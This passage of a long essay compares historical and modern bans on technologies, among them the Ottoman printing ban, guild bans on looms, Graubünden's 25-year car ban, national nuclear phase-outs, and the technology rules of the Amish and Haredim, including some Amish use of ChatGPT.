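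Japan's modern gun law grew out of the American-led occupation after the Second World War, which ordered the Japanese government to collect civilian weapons. The government at first resisted and tried to exempt swords, but by the end of March 1946 it had collected 395,891 rifles, 384,212 hunting guns and 897,786 Japanese swords, among other weapons. Foreign troops searched homes in some prefectures, and the police spread rumours that the soldiers had special detectors. Because an outside power imposed the removal, it was not an internal ban, but Japan chose to keep the rules when it regained independence in 1952. Enomoto thinks that force cannot explain why the public came to support them, and says that researchers still need to find out what does.

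### The Ottoman ban on printing

According to the usual account, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485, his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, and the Ottoman Empire therefore went without the press until 1727. The ban supposedly benefited scribes, who made their living by copying, and religious scholars, whose authority depended partly on controlling texts.

Schwartz's *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017) traces the supposed bans by two sultans to a rumour among early modern Europeans. Ottoman writers adopted the rumour in the nineteenth century, and historians in the twentieth turned it into an accepted fact. Schwartz concludes that the available sources do not support the claim that the sultans banned printing (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?*, 2023). Like Sandberg, she thinks Europeans used the story to explain Ottoman backwardness.

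*Printing banned by Islam?* (Pearse, 2009) quotes an early European visitor who wrote that the Turks would not print their sacred books because they thought the books "would no longer be scriptures if they were printed". He added that they refused public clocks in case these weakened the authority of the muezzins, who call Muslims to prayer. If he was right, the Turks declined the press without a decree forbidding it. Pearse also passes on a suggestion from the historian John-Paul Ghobrial that one report of a ban may refer to a narrower rule that stopped non-Muslims from printing in the language of the Muslim rulers. Pearse is not sure about this, and the surviving evidence doesn't settle it.

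Jewish printers were working in Istanbul, the Ottoman capital, by the end of the fifteenth century. In 1727 Sultan Ahmed III approved a press run by İbrahim Müteferrika, a scholar and convert to Islam. It printed books from 1729 to 1742. According to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*, the sultan's decree listed as many as ten benefits of printing and predicted that books would become numerous. But printing in Turkish and Arabic began in earnest only in the nineteenth century.

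That delay is the best evidence against the usual story, because printing should have spread soon after 1727 if a ban had been the main obstacle. The permission still excluded religious works, which probably lost Müteferrika many potential readers, but weak demand for printed books explains the slow start better than a prohibition does. It is possible that a sultan issued a ban and the document was lost, but a ban that left no reliable trace can't serve as an example of how bans work. Even if one existed, it would mostly have kept out a technology that Muslim readers had not yet begun to use.

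### Ribbon looms and gig mills

Guilds and workers obtained bans on textile machines, including the ribbon loom, which was spreading through the Low Countries and Germany by the early seventeenth century. The loom let one person weave several ribbons at once, while a traditional weaver made one at a time.

Karl Marx collected many of the bans on the ribbon loom in *Capital* (1867). He begins with a story that the authorities in Danzig had the inventor secretly strangled or drowned because they feared his machine would make beggars of the weavers. The story deserves little trust, since an Italian abbot published it in 1636 from another man's memory of events many decades earlier. The later bans are better documented. In Leiden, ribbon weavers rioted until the town council prohibited the loom. The Dutch States General restricted it several times, then permitted it on certain conditions in December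 1661. Cologne banned it in 1676, and the Holy Roman Emperor forbade it throughout Germany in 1685. Hamburg's senate ordered a public burning of the loom.

The emperor's ban was hard to enforce because hundreds of princes and cities governed the empire, and each decided how seriously to take it. Charles VI repeated the ban in 1719, which suggests that his subjects had not obeyed it. Saxony openly allowed the loom in 1765. By then, competition from Basel was a worse problem for the German guilds, which could have a loom burned in Hamburg but had no power in a Swiss city outside the emperor's control. Merchants had brought looms to Basel from the Netherlands in the late 1660s, the city council let them continue over the objections of local ribbon makers, and the city became a major exporter of ribbons.

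England's ban on the gig mill lasted longer, for more than 250 years, though for much of that time it had little effect in some of the places that made the most cloth. The gig mill used a rotating drum covered with teasels, which are prickly plant heads, to raise the surface of woollen cloth before workers called shearmen trimmed it. Parliament banned the machine in 1551–52 on the ground that it damaged the cloth. Clothiers in Gloucestershire used gig mills anyway and argued that theirs were not the machine the law described. When manufacturers in Wiltshire began to install them around 1800, the shearmen petitioned Parliament and tried to have the law enforced, and some attacked mills. Parliament suspended the law in 1803 and repealed it in 1809. In 1812, when the Luddites were wrecking machines across the Midlands and the north, Parliament made destroying stocking frames a capital crime.

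### Interests or identity

Economists usually explain such bans by what established producers and rulers could lose. In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), the economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that people whom a new technique would ruin can't defeat it in the market, so they turn to politics. They often organise better than those who would benefit, because each of them has a lot to lose, while each buyer of cheaper ribbon gains very little.

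In *The Technology Trap* (2019), Carl Benedikt Frey argues that before the Industrial Revolution, governments often sided with workers against machines because they feared riots more than they wanted cheaper goods. British governments changed sides when merchants and manufacturers had gained political influence and competition with other countries had made machines more valuable to the state. The history of the gig mill fits this account well. The shearmen had the same complaint in 1802 as in earlier centuries, but Parliament now wanted to please the merchants and manufacturers.

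In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson focus on rulers who fear losing power. A ruler normally welcomes innovation because he can collect more tax from a richer country, but he may block it if it would help someone replace him. They predict that blocking is most likely when a ruler faces moderate competition for power and little threat from abroad. A very secure ruler would have little reason to block innovation, and one facing strong competition could not risk it. The Tokugawa followed this pattern fairly closely. They restricted gunsmiths when they distrusted their lords, relaxed some of the rules in the eighteenth century when their power was secure, and reversed the policy when foreign warships appeared.

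Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar of technology policy, put more weight on identity. In the World Economic Forum's *Why do people resist new technologies?*, which summarises his book *Innovation and Its Enemies*, he argues that people tend to reject a technology that replaces part of their humanity and welcome one that adds to it. They will even put up with a bad machine if it serves their wish for purpose, meaning or inclusion. For example, early tractors were little better than horses, and some critics joked that they would be worth more if they could reproduce. Juma also considers interests, and says that opposition grows when the public expects a few people to get the benefits while everyone shares the risks, and that the balance of power in society will decide a technology's fate.

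Both accounts use the Ottoman case. In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), Acemoglu and Robinson use the two sultans as an example of rulers who feared that books would weaken their control. Juma says that Ottoman rulers opposed printing the Koran for nearly 400 years because it would have undermined religious leaders. His claim is narrower and may be partly right. But if both theories can convincingly explain a general ban that probably never existed, a convincing explanation is weak evidence for either theory.

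A better way to compare them is by what the opponents did when they could have the technology on their own terms. People protecting their position should then accept it, whereas people who object to what it does to their way of life should still refuse. The samurai accepted the gun, and on Juma's own account, Ottoman rulers gave way on printing when it seemed to strengthen them. The ribbon weavers and shearmen are harder to judge because nobody offered them the machines on terms that would have protected their work, but their complaints were largely about losing that work. These cases favour the economists, but this is to be expected, since rulers and guilds have the most obvious interests to protect.

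Of the Japanese evidence, the sword best supports Juma's argument. Wearing two swords brought a samurai no income, but it showed that he was a samurai, and the authorities worked harder to stop villagers from wearing swords than to stop them from keeping guns at home. In 1876 a new government forbade most people, former samurai included, to wear swords in public. As lupusyonderboy notes, the largest samurai rebellion of the era followed within a year. But the government had also abolished the samurai's hereditary stipends in 1876, so the rebels had lost their income as well as the right to wear swords.

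## Bans by voters and parliaments: cars and nuclear power

Rulers and guilds had looms and gig mills banned to protect particular trades. In Graubünden, voters kept cars off the roads for most of the ban's 25 years, and later in the twentieth century voters or elected parliaments in several countries shut working nuclear power stations. These decisions come closer than a guild's to showing what a whole society will do without. But women could not vote in Graubünden's cantonal ballots until 1972, and hardly any of the men who voted on the car ban owned a car.

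### Twenty-five years of votes on the car

The canton's government banned cars from every road in the canton on its own authority in August 1900, after complaints about what the local press called motorised "monsters". The government said that cars had already endangered the mail and other traffic, and that more such incidents could lead to catastrophes. The order almost certainly dates from 17 August. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court's *Urteil vom 1. Oktober 1920* (1920), which decided a lawsuit over the ban, quotes the order under that date, and Swissinfo gives the same day. Landwehr gives 24 August.

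For the next ten years the government and the cantonal parliament tried to loosen the ban, and the voters tightened it. The government granted a few permits that it could withdraw at any time. In November 1906 parliament opened certain roads to drivers who paid a fee of 50 francs. Opponents forced a referendum, and on 13 October 1907 the voters emphatically restored the total ban. The government tried again in 1910 with a narrower plan, but parliament agreed to open only the road from the cantonal border to Chur, the capital. Even that provoked a popular initiative, a proposal that citizens can bring to a vote themselves. In March 1911 the voters accepted the initiative, which wrote the ban into law, covered lorries and motorcycles as well as cars, and took away the government's power to grant permits.

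Army vehicles were exempt under federal rules. During the First World War the canton needed other motor vehicles too. At its request, the federal government used its emergency powers in June 1918 to let the canton license vehicles that carried food, wood, coal and other necessities. It added medical vehicles in October. The canton licensed 22 vehicles in all. When the emergency powers were about to lapse, the government and parliament proposed to keep allowing cars for a few listed purposes, under strict rules and on chosen roads. On 21 March 1920 the voters rejected the proposal by 14,644 to 6,754, and the government cancelled the permits from 1 June.

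The ban came closest to making the canton's own residents give up cars they already used in the summer of 1920, when permit holders who had driven lawfully on local roads for up to two years had to stop. In 1900, most of the motorists who had caused the trouble were visitors, who could go on driving at home. L. Kofmel of Chur and several others, at least some of whom held permits, sued the canton. They argued that no other canton, and no civilised state, still closed its whole territory to cars, and that speed limits and restrictions on Sunday driving could reduce the danger and dust to a tolerable level.

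The Swiss Federal Supreme Court dismissed the suit without deciding whether the ban was necessary. It required only that the canton could cite serious public interests, such as health or safety, and that the ban was not based on whim or dislike of an innovation. The judges contrasted the case with one from Lucerne, where they had overturned a ban on building a crematorium because the government had offered no grounds of public order or decency. This rule gave a canton that simply disliked cars a strong reason to cite safety. Official explanations of such bans therefore probably understate how much people objected to cars for reasons that better cars would not have addressed.

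After 1920 the voters began to relent. On 13 March 1921 the canton allowed cars for medical purposes, fire brigades and certain other occupations, according to Swiss Spectator's *Graubünden Car Free 1900-1925*. On 24 June 1923 voters approved a law that opened some roads to cars on trial. The trial lapsed at the end of 1924, according to a government notice in a motoring paper digitised by Zwischengas, a Swiss classic-car website. A French-language notice on the same site reports that the 1911 law applied again in full after another vote on 18 January, evidently in 1925. On 21 June 1925 voters lifted the ban, with 52% in favour.

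The vote of 1923 contradicts Swissinfo and Steiner (2025), *Graubünden’s hairpin turn from car-free to four-wheel drive*, which both say that voters refused every relaxation until that day. The sources also disagree on the number of ballots. Swissinfo, Hofmann and Swiss Spectator count ten, while Landwehr and Documentation Library St. Moritz's *Petrol* count nine. Landwehr lists a federal vote on motor traffic separately, and adding it to his nine cantonal votes would give ten. The historian Simon Bundi, who curated an exhibition on the canton's motoring history, counts seven, according to a review of the exhibition in Zwischengas. The review describes all seven as initiatives, but at least the vote of 1920 was not one.

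### Who opposed cars, and why

Graubünden's mountain roads were narrow, unpaved and built for coaches. Carriage drivers feared that a car coming round a bend would make their horses bolt and drag everyone down the mountainside. The physicist Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen, who spent his holidays at Pontresina, wrote in 1905 to ask whether the horses there were still afraid of cars. The Documentation Library St. Moritz describes the roads as living spaces shared by carriages, bicycles, children, animals and pedestrians, and a car moving at 20 kilometres an hour was enough to disrupt that shared use.

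Money was a large part of the objection. Graubünden is the largest canton by area but has few people, and Bundi told Steiner that people seriously doubted whether so few taxpayers could pay for roads fit for cars. Landwehr reports that the communes, the canton's local authorities, were largely responsible for the roads. In many places they had built and maintained them at no charge. The canton's costly new Rhaetian Railway also stood to lose freight to lorries.

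The motorists who would benefit were rich and mostly came from elsewhere. In one leaflet, which Hofmann reprints, opponents of the car asked who would pay the farmer for the dust that settled on both sides of the road, and who would compensate the homeowner whose property lost value. They asked whether the road was there for "us or for foreign motorists", and compared drivers to the tyrants whose castles the people of Graubünden had pulled down centuries before. In another appeal, opponents asked voters whether they wanted to toil for people who roared past them with haughty contempt. When the federal government in Bern pressed for looser rules, opponents warned of dictation from outside.

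Many resorts at first supported the ban, even though their guests were the people most likely to own cars. The press explained that visitors from Hamburg, Berlin or London wanted rest, and that racing drivers would chase away the regulars. For some years the hotels, the hauliers, the railway and the farmers all supported the ban, for different reasons.

Economic interests explain much of this, as they do with the ribbon weavers and shearmen. But hauliers and hoteliers can hardly have supplied a majority of more than two to one in 1920. The farmers who did had some money at stake, through dust on their fields and the cost of road repairs, and they also seem to have objected to strangers taking over roads they regarded as theirs. The 1920 proposal would have admitted cars only for selected purposes and under strict supervision. That would have met much of the complaint about rich tourists,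 but the farmers still voted it down. A year later they seem to have accepted cars for doctors and firemen, so by then it mattered a good deal to them who was driving and why.

### How opinion turned

Most accounts credit the war. The army took most of the canton's horses, and according to the Documentation Library St. Moritz, moving goods became much more expensive. Military lorries appeared in the valleys, and other lorries had to bring in food. Doctors demanded cars to reach patients in remote villages, and the influenza epidemic of 1918 strengthened their case. A wartime report in the motoring press, reproduced by Zwischengas, claimed that the population had lost its fear of cars after seeing army vehicles on the roads every day. The writer favoured cars and regretted that roads worth some 42 million francs lay almost idle now that the railway had taken their traffic.

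He was too optimistic, since voters rejected even limited use of cars by a wide margin after the war. People may have learned from the war what motor vehicles could do, but most evidently saw the war as an emergency and wanted their roads back when it was over.

The post bus was more likely to change their minds, because it ran in peacetime and ordinary people rode in it. On 15 June 1919 the federal post office opened a route between Reichenau and Flims that shortened the journey by two hours and 50 minutes. The canton could not forbid it, because a federal service was not subject to cantonal law, and the order that cancelled the other permits in 1920 did not affect the buses. For many residents the post bus was their first contact with a motor vehicle. Buses gradually replaced the mail coaches on routes away from the railway. The first votes to relax the ban came after this service began,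 and initially favoured local needs. Meanwhile the resorts had begun to fear that motorists would take their holidays elsewhere.

The canton was also losing its power to decide alone. In 1920 the judges had noted that the federal government and parliament believed only a change to the federal constitution could force a canton to admit cars. Voters approved such a change in 1921, and it let the federal government open roads needed for through traffic, as another motoring paper digitised by Zwischengas explained. Graubünden's ban would probably have become patchy even if its voters had kept it.

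The result in June 1925 was close, and opponents complained that many farmers had already taken their cattle up to the summer pastures and could not vote. Steiner thinks there is some basis for the suspicion that somebody chose the date for this reason. The dates of the other votes lend it some support. Voters opened roads to cars in June 1923 and June 1925, when the farmers were away, but upheld or restored the ban in October 1907, March 1911, March 1920 and January 1925, when the farmers were at home. However, six votes are a small sample, opinion was moving in the car's favour over the same years, and the ban did not return after the farmers came down in autumn 1925. The season may therefore have decided a close result without causing the underlying change.

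Driving became legal the next day, 22 June. Some opponents scattered nails on the roads. The police enforced speed limits of 12 kilometres an hour in villages and 40 outside them. The canton banned larger coaches until 1927 and continued to ban vans and lorries from valleys that the railway served. Only 136 passenger cars were registered at the end of 1925. The Documentation Library St. Moritz gives a figure of 1,051 for 1930, labelled as a rate per thousand inhabitants, but this must be the total. Swissinfo says the number of vehicles rose tenfold within six years. From 1934 the federal government helped to pay for mountain roads, which removed one of the farmers' best arguments. Today the canton has about 126,000 cars for 200,000 people, one of the highest rates of car ownership in Switzerland.

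A ban on Prince Edward Island, a rural Canadian province, followed much the same course. The provincial government banned cars in 1908, when the island had seven, because they frightened horses and the roads were poor. When it tried in 1913 to allow driving on three days a week, the public protested, and an estimated 90% of people at local meetings that summer supported the ban. The government then let each school district decide for itself. For some years motorists had to have their cars towed across the districts that still refused. The province lifted the ban in 1919, after enough districts had changed their minds.

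People in Graubünden valued their way of life partly because it was the one they had, and this attachment first counted against the car and later in its favour. Before 1914 they were used to quiet roads, horses and a new railway, and they needed a strong reason to exchange these for dust and strangers. According to Zwischengas's description of Bundi's exhibition, the car was not yet part of how anybody in the canton lived. Once the doctor came in a car and the bus went down to the valley every day, these became familiar too, and enforcing a full ban would have meant taking something away from local people.

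The ban is therefore weaker evidence that people will give up a technology than its length suggests. For most of those 25 years, voters were refusing a machine that other people owned. Still, they rejected a technology that the rest of Europe was adopting, and they revoked 22 permits even after the vehicles had proved useful. Once thousands of households had cars, the canton's politics shifted in favour of them, and its authorities lobbied hard for money to build more roads.

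### Countries that shut working reactors

Some countries closed their nuclear power stations after the plants had supplied homes and factories for years. In Germany, they produced more than a fifth of the electricity. The table lists the main decisions.

| Country | Trigger | Decision | What replaced the electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Domestic protest over a finished plant | Referendum of 5 November 1978, 50.5% against starting it | Hydropower, coal and gas, imports |
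| Italy | The Chernobyl accident, 1986 | Referendum of November 1987, majorities of about 72% to 81% on three questions | Oil, gas, imports |
| Germany | The Fukushima accident, 2011 | Parliamentary vote of 30 June 2011, 513 to 79 | Coal and imports at first, increasingly wind and solar |
| Taiwan | Fukushima and a long-standing anti-nuclear movement | Law of 2017, then expiry of licences; last reactor closed on 17 May 2025 | Gas, coal, some renewables |

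Austria's unused reactor, the borderline case of non-development, stood at Zwentendorf, on the Danube. Voters rejected it by fewer than 30,000 votes out of more than three million. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote against the plant whatever they thought of nuclear power. He stayed in office, and within weeks parliament passed a law against nuclear power. A conventional power station at nearby Dürnrohr later filled some of the role planned for the reactor.

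Italy had working reactors when it held a referendum on nuclear power in 1987. The three questions concerned the state's power to choose sites over the objections of local authorities, payments to communities that accepted a plant, and whether the national power company could take part in nuclear projects abroad. None was directly about closing the reactors. After large majorities in the vote, politicians took the result as a verdict on nuclear power in general, and the last plants formally closed in 1990. They had supplied only a few per cent of the country's electricity. Italy has since imported a great deal of power from France, which generates most of its own in nuclear plants, so Italians still use some nuclear electricity. Silvio Berlusconi's government later planned new reactors, but none had been built when 94% of those who voted in a referendum in June 2011, three months after Fukushima,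 rejected the plan.

Germany went furthest in closing nuclear plants it relied on. A government of Social Democrats and Greens passed a phase-out law in 2002. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of twelve years in 2010, but reversed that decision months later, after the Fukushima accident. Eight of the country's 17 reactors stopped for good in 2011, and a new law required the rest to close in stages by the end of 2022. After Russia cut its gas deliveries in 2022, parliament let the last three run until 15 April 2023. The government went ahead with the exit even though a poll for the broadcaster ARD that month found that 59% of Germans thought it was wrong and 34% thought it was right. Germany had earlier agreed to pay the power companies about €2.4 billion in compensation.

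A 2017 law required all of Taiwan's reactors to stop by 2025. In a referendum in November 2018, about 59% voted to delete the deadline, and the legislature did so. The phase-out continued anyway, because the government did not extend the reactors' operating licences and they expired one after another. In 2024 gas and coal generated roughly four-fifths of the island's electricity, and Taiwan has to import almost all of both.

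### What the German closures cost

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated the damage done by closing the reactors. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly power-plant data to predict how much each plant would generate under given conditions. They then ran the model as if the closed reactors were still operating and compared the result with actual generation. Comparing Germany before and after 2011 would not have isolated the effect of the closures, because demand, fuel prices and the supply of renewable power also changed.

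They found that coal-fired plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of this came from deaths caused by air pollution, which they had estimated at about 1,100 a year in an earlier version of the paper. They weighed this cost against the lower risk of an accident and the smaller amount of nuclear waste. They concluded that policymakers would have to considerably overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile.

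The result depends on the assumption that Germany would have built as much wind and solar power with its reactors running. If the phase-out led politicians and investors to build renewables faster, the study overstates the cost of the phase-out. Defenders of the policy can point to a large expansion of renewables. Between 2010 and 2022, annual renewable output rose by roughly 150 terawatt-hours, while nuclear output fell by about 105. Coal-fired output also fell over the whole period.

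These figures are consistent with the study, because coal would presumably have fallen further if the reactors had stayed open. Germany had been subsidising renewables since well before Fukushima, so much of their expansion would probably have happened anyway. The high end of the range also depends on the monetary value assigned to an early death. The direction of the result seems sound for the first years after 2011, when wind and solar power could not yet replace both coal and nuclear plants. It is less certain for the closures of 2021 to 2023, which came after the period the study covered.

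Whatever the exact figure, hardly any Germans could have noticed this harm in daily life. People who died early from air pollution did not know that the reactor closures had contributed. A ban on cars in 2011, by contrast, would have immediately angered millions of drivers.

### Reversals

Several of these countries have since reconsidered. Belgium passed a phase-out law in 2003 and repealed it on 15 May 2025, by 102 votes to 8 with 31 abstentions. Its government had already decided in 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, to keep two reactors running for another ten years. Two other reactors closed anyway in the autumn of 2025, because a plant needs an operator willing to invest in it, and the owner, Engie, had long been preparing to shut them.

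Taiwan's legislature changed the law four days before the country's last reactor closed, to let operators apply to run a plant for up to 20 years beyond its original 40. In August 2025 Taiwan held a referendum on whether to restart the reactor's plant, Maanshan, if regulators judged it safe. About 74% of those who voted said yes, but their 4.3 million votes fell short of the roughly five million the law required. By the end of the year the state utility, Taipower, was nonetheless preparing a plan to restart the plant.

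Italy and Switzerland have moved to permit new nuclear plants. In October 2025, Giorgia Meloni's cabinet approved a bill that would give Italy a legal framework for modern reactors, despite the two referendums. In August 2025, the Swiss government asked its parliament to lift a ban on new plants that voters approved in 2017. New plants in either country would still need investors and would not produce electricity for years.

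Swiss voters have twice declined to close their existing nuclear plants while agreeing not to build new ones. On 23 September 1990 they rejected a proposal to phase out nuclear power but accepted a ten-year moratorium on building new plants. In November 2016, 54% voted against a fixed timetable for closing the existing reactors, and six months later 58% accepted an energy law that forbade new ones. These votes are unusually direct evidence that it is easier to stop a technology from being built than to remove it, since the country, the technology and the fears were the same in each pair. However, the questions also differed in other ways. The 2017 law, for example, included support for renewable energy, which was popular.

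### Why electricity was easier to do without than it looks

A country can shut down a nuclear reactor without disrupting most people's daily lives, as long as other plants or a neighbour's grid can supply enough electricity. The losses fall on a fairly small group, such as the plants' workers, their owners and the towns that depended on them. Governments can compensate some of them, as Germany did with the power companies. A substitute therefore makes a ban easier, though it may do harm of its own.

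The timing of the exceptions fits this account, because governments became much less willing to forgo a technology when the alternative ran short. When gas became scarce and expensive in 2022, Germany postponed its last nuclear closures and Belgium gave up a large part of its phase-out. A century earlier, Graubünden's ban had been easiest to keep while horses and the railway could do the work, and the canton asked for permission to license lorries after the army took the horses.

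A substitute has to do the job that users care about, even if it is worse in other respects. A lamp works the same on electricity from coal as on electricity from uranium. But the mail coach from Reichenau to Flims arrived almost three hours later than a bus, so it was not an equal substitute for travellers, and the difference could matter even more to a doctor on the way to a patient.

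## Bans by religious communities: the Amish and the Haredim

The men of Graubünden mostly voted against a machine that other people owned, whereas the Amish and the Haredim forbid themselves things that everyone around them uses. Cars pass Amish farms in Ohio all day, and a Haredi customer can buy a smartphone at any shopping centre near Lakewood, New Jersey. Neither community can keep a product off the market, yet some of their bans have lasted for generations.

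Newsday's *How an Orthodox Jewish scholar found an unexpected home among the Amish* (2026) describes Rivka Neriya-Ben Shahar's book *Strictly Observant* (2024) as the first comparative study of the Amish and the Haredim. Neriya-Ben Shahar is an Orthodox Jew from Jerusalem who has visited the Amish more than 100 times. Amish congregations make their own decisions about technology, while Haredi rabbis decide for their followers. AI has now reached both communities, partly through ordinary telephone lines.

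### How an Amish church decides

The Amish are a Christian group descended from the Anabaptists, radical Protestants whom European governments persecuted for baptising adults instead of infants. They have no central authority, and each of the roughly 2,600 Amish churches in the United States makes its own decisions about technology, as Erik German (2026) reports in *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI*, an article for New York Magazine. A church, or district, is typically a few dozen families who live close enough to reach one another by horse and buggy.

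The district's rules are called its Ordnung. According to Amish America's *Six Examples of Amish Church Rules* (2024), the Ordnung is usually unwritten, and members review and affirm it twice a year at a council service before communion. Most members would struggle to recite it. Children absorb it at home, so parents do more than bishops to pass it on. The rules differ widely between churches. Some forbid indoor plumbing and linoleum, while others let members drive tractors much as other people drive cars. A small church in Stevensville, Montana, has written rules that allow electricity in the house, word processors with no internet connection, and basic mobile phones for people who need them at work, but no cars.

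An Amish church usually first encounters a new device when a member starts using it, often for his business, rather than through a formal proposal. The leaders may let him continue for a while if he is willing to give it up should the church decide against it. Other members watch how it affects him and his household. They also watch their non-Amish neighbours, who have generally had it for years. Jameson Wetmore, an engineer turned social researcher at Arizona State University, says the Amish use the rest of America as an experiment. Members discuss the device, and the ministers try to bring them to agreement before the next council service, because a divided church is not supposed to take communion together.

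A member who keeps a forbidden device first gets a visit and a reprimand. Amish leaders generally try to settle such conflicts before turning to formal discipline, according to Amish America. If he still refuses to give up the device, the church can ask him to confess, then expel and shun him. Members then limit their dealings with him and may, for example, decline to eat at the same table. The church shuns only people who chose baptism as adults and promised to keep the Ordnung, so they are formally punished for breaking that promise and not just for owning the device. It takes them back if they confess.

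Members of an Amish church therefore decide every six months whether to renew its bans. Over the 25 years of Graubünden's car ban, an Amish church would have reaffirmed its rules about 50 times. Members affirm the Ordnung openly, and one who objects may hold up communion for all his relatives, so they are less free to dissent than Swiss voters. But a rule that most members have come to resent is unlikely to survive many reviews. The church in Stevensville has already relaxed its rules on the colours a bridal party may wear.

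The Amish do not object to technology in itself. Elizabethtown College, which runs a research programme on the Amish, reports that they reject televisions, radios and personal computers outright but readily buy gas grills, shop tools and some farm equipment. Kelly (2010), who visited them several times, calls them "ingenious hackers and tinkerers" in *Lessons of Amish Hackers*. According to Wetmore (2007), in *Amish Technology*, they require a technology to reinforce their tradition, not just fit it, and they value humility, equality and simplicity above all. A car fails this standard because it is fast and glamorous and lets its owner show off.

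### The telephone outside the house

The telephone was the first device to cause trouble, according to the sociologist Donald Kraybill, a leading authority on the Amish. Upworthy's *The Amish are known for their old-fashioned lifestyle* (2026) quotes him from a PBS documentary, where he explains the worry that people who could call would have less reason to visit. By 1910 the Amish had banned telephones from the home, but they kept using public ones. Many districts later let several families share a telephone in a small booth at the end of a lane or between two farms.

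An Amish farmer can use the telephone in a shared booth to call the vet or order feed, just as he could use one in his kitchen. But he has to walk there, and a neighbour may be waiting, so he is unlikely to chat for an hour. Nobody can interrupt his family's dinner by ringing him, and if he wants company he still has to go and see somebody. The booth keeps most of the telephone's usefulness to the farm while preventing most of its effect on visiting, which suggests that the Amish did not object to the device itself.

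The booth was probably also a compromise between members who wanted telephones and members who didn't. But a church could have compromised in many other ways, such as allowing telephones in the house for an hour a day, and it chose to keep them out of the house. Similarly, members may not own or drive a car, but they may ride in one that someone else drives. Because they must find a driver for every journey, they will make fewer journeys. Kraybill, quoted in the Institute for Family Studies' *A Third Way*, says the taboo on owning cars is there to keep travel local and the community face to face.

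This approach is harder to apply when one device has many uses. Peaceful Societies, a university website that summarises Wetmore's paper, gives the example of inverters, which turn current from a battery into the kind that household appliances need. An inverter that runs a permitted machine could also run a television or a computer, so a church that allows inverters has to trust its members to plug in only what is permitted.

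A church can also harm itself by restricting technology too much. In WKSU's *Wooster Researchers Examine the Complexities of Amish Life in the 21st Century*, the anthropologist David McConnell says that only about one Amish man in seven now makes a living from farming. He blames competition from very large farms and the price of land in Holmes County, Ohio. But David Kline, an Amish farmer and author, recalls a conservative bishop telling him that the churches were partly at fault, because they had limited farm technology so much that some farmers "just gave up".

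If the bishop was right, the restrictions weakened farming, the work the Amish most wanted to protect, and may eventually have led them to adopt more technology. Men who leave farming often start businesses, which need technology that farms do not. In 2013 Michigan Public reported that the Amish were adopting technology faster, partly because more of them had become entrepreneurs. One of them, a deli owner in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, kept his accounts with pencil and paper but said he would love to have accounting software.

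### Chatbots in Holmes County

Holmes County has the country's highest concentration of Amish people. German visited the Wengerd family there in 2026. Daniel Wengerd is a minister in an Old Order church, one of the more traditional kind, whose members don't drive cars, own televisions or connect their homes to the electrical grid. He took part in the church's decisions to forbid smartphones and social media and to allow electric bicycles, flip phones, solar power and filtered internet access. His cousin Ian owns a metal-fabrication company with about 30 workers and began testing AI soon after it came out. Futurism's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*, which draws on German's article, says men in the county use AI to write emails, draft contracts and make spreadsheets. Ian told German he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail.

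Lewis Wengerd, 21, belongs to a church that bans smartphones, but he has used ChatGPT by calling its toll-free number on his flip phone. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* quotes his account. The concrete contractor he works for wanted to buy an excavating machine and asked him to look into it, and he had no computer to hand. He doesn't seem to have broken any rule, because the ban covered only smartphones and ChatGPT had become available on any phone.

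Few Amish people seem to have used AI so far. Marcus Yoder, a historian at the Amish and Mennonite Heritage Center, estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have internet access and that fewer than 10 percent of those have tried generative AI. In a settlement of about 40,000 people, that would be fewer than 2,000. This is one person's estimate, and it counts only people with internet access, so it may miss those who use AI only by calling it from a flip phone. Most of the enthusiasm in German's article comes from a single extended family, which German calls a clan of early adopters. Mary, an Amish reader who commented on Amish America's summary of the article, said the whole thing was unheard of to her.

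The house rule still has much of its intended effect. None of the people German interviewed uses a smartphone, and they use the internet almost entirely at work, through Christian filtering services. John Wengerd, 19, said he can't lie in bed for half an hour asking a chatbot questions, because when he goes home he is riding a horse or feeding chickens. But a church that judges technologies by their effects on families might reasonably take an interest in how Daniel used ChatGPT. It helped him write a Valentine's note to his wife, who suspected as much because the note was too eloquent. The family still teases him about it.

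One objection to learning from the Amish is that AI changes too fast for anyone to judge it one item at a time. The historian Dixie Dillon Lane considers this objection in Front Porch Republic's *Magnifica Humanitas, Artificial Intelligence, and Amish Country*, an essay on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical about technology. She says she can't wisely assess every new form of AI that appears on her screen, and that even within a community most people would eventually give up trying. By the time a church had assessed one product, companies would have released several more.

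She proposes deciding about the whole category first. The Amish had rejected owning and driving cars in general, so they could work out when they might ride in one. If they ever had to consider Teslas, they would already have a starting point. Similarly, a school could decide that AI will not play a significant part in the classroom and then consider exceptions.

Ruling on whole categories of technology would save a lot of work, but a category is useful only if its meaning stays stable for a while. "Car" has meant much the same thing for a century. "Smartphone" also seemed a clear category until Lewis Wengerd got a chatbot on a phone that wasn't a smartphone. Rules about place and occasion should hold up better, because a church can keep something out of the house without keeping track of new models. Even these rules are under strain now that many Amish people carry mobile phones. McConnell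 asks how you can be separate from the world "if you can carry the world in your pocket."

### How Haredi bans work

The Haredim have no central authority either. The Nation's *The Jewish Case Against AI* points out that no meeting of rabbis can bind all of them. Each Hasidic group follows its own leader, the rebbe. The non-Hasidic "Lithuanian" Haredim mainly follow the heads of their yeshivas, where boys and men study religious texts. A ban usually starts as a letter that senior rabbis sign and circulate.

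Outsiders often misread such letters, according to Yossi Gestetner, a marketing executive active in the Hasidic community. He told the Jewish newspaper The Forward (*There is no Hasidic ban on tech*) that many rabbis recommend limits on personal use of the internet but do not forbid it. They advise people not to keep a computer at home, for example, or carry a smartphone unless they really need one.

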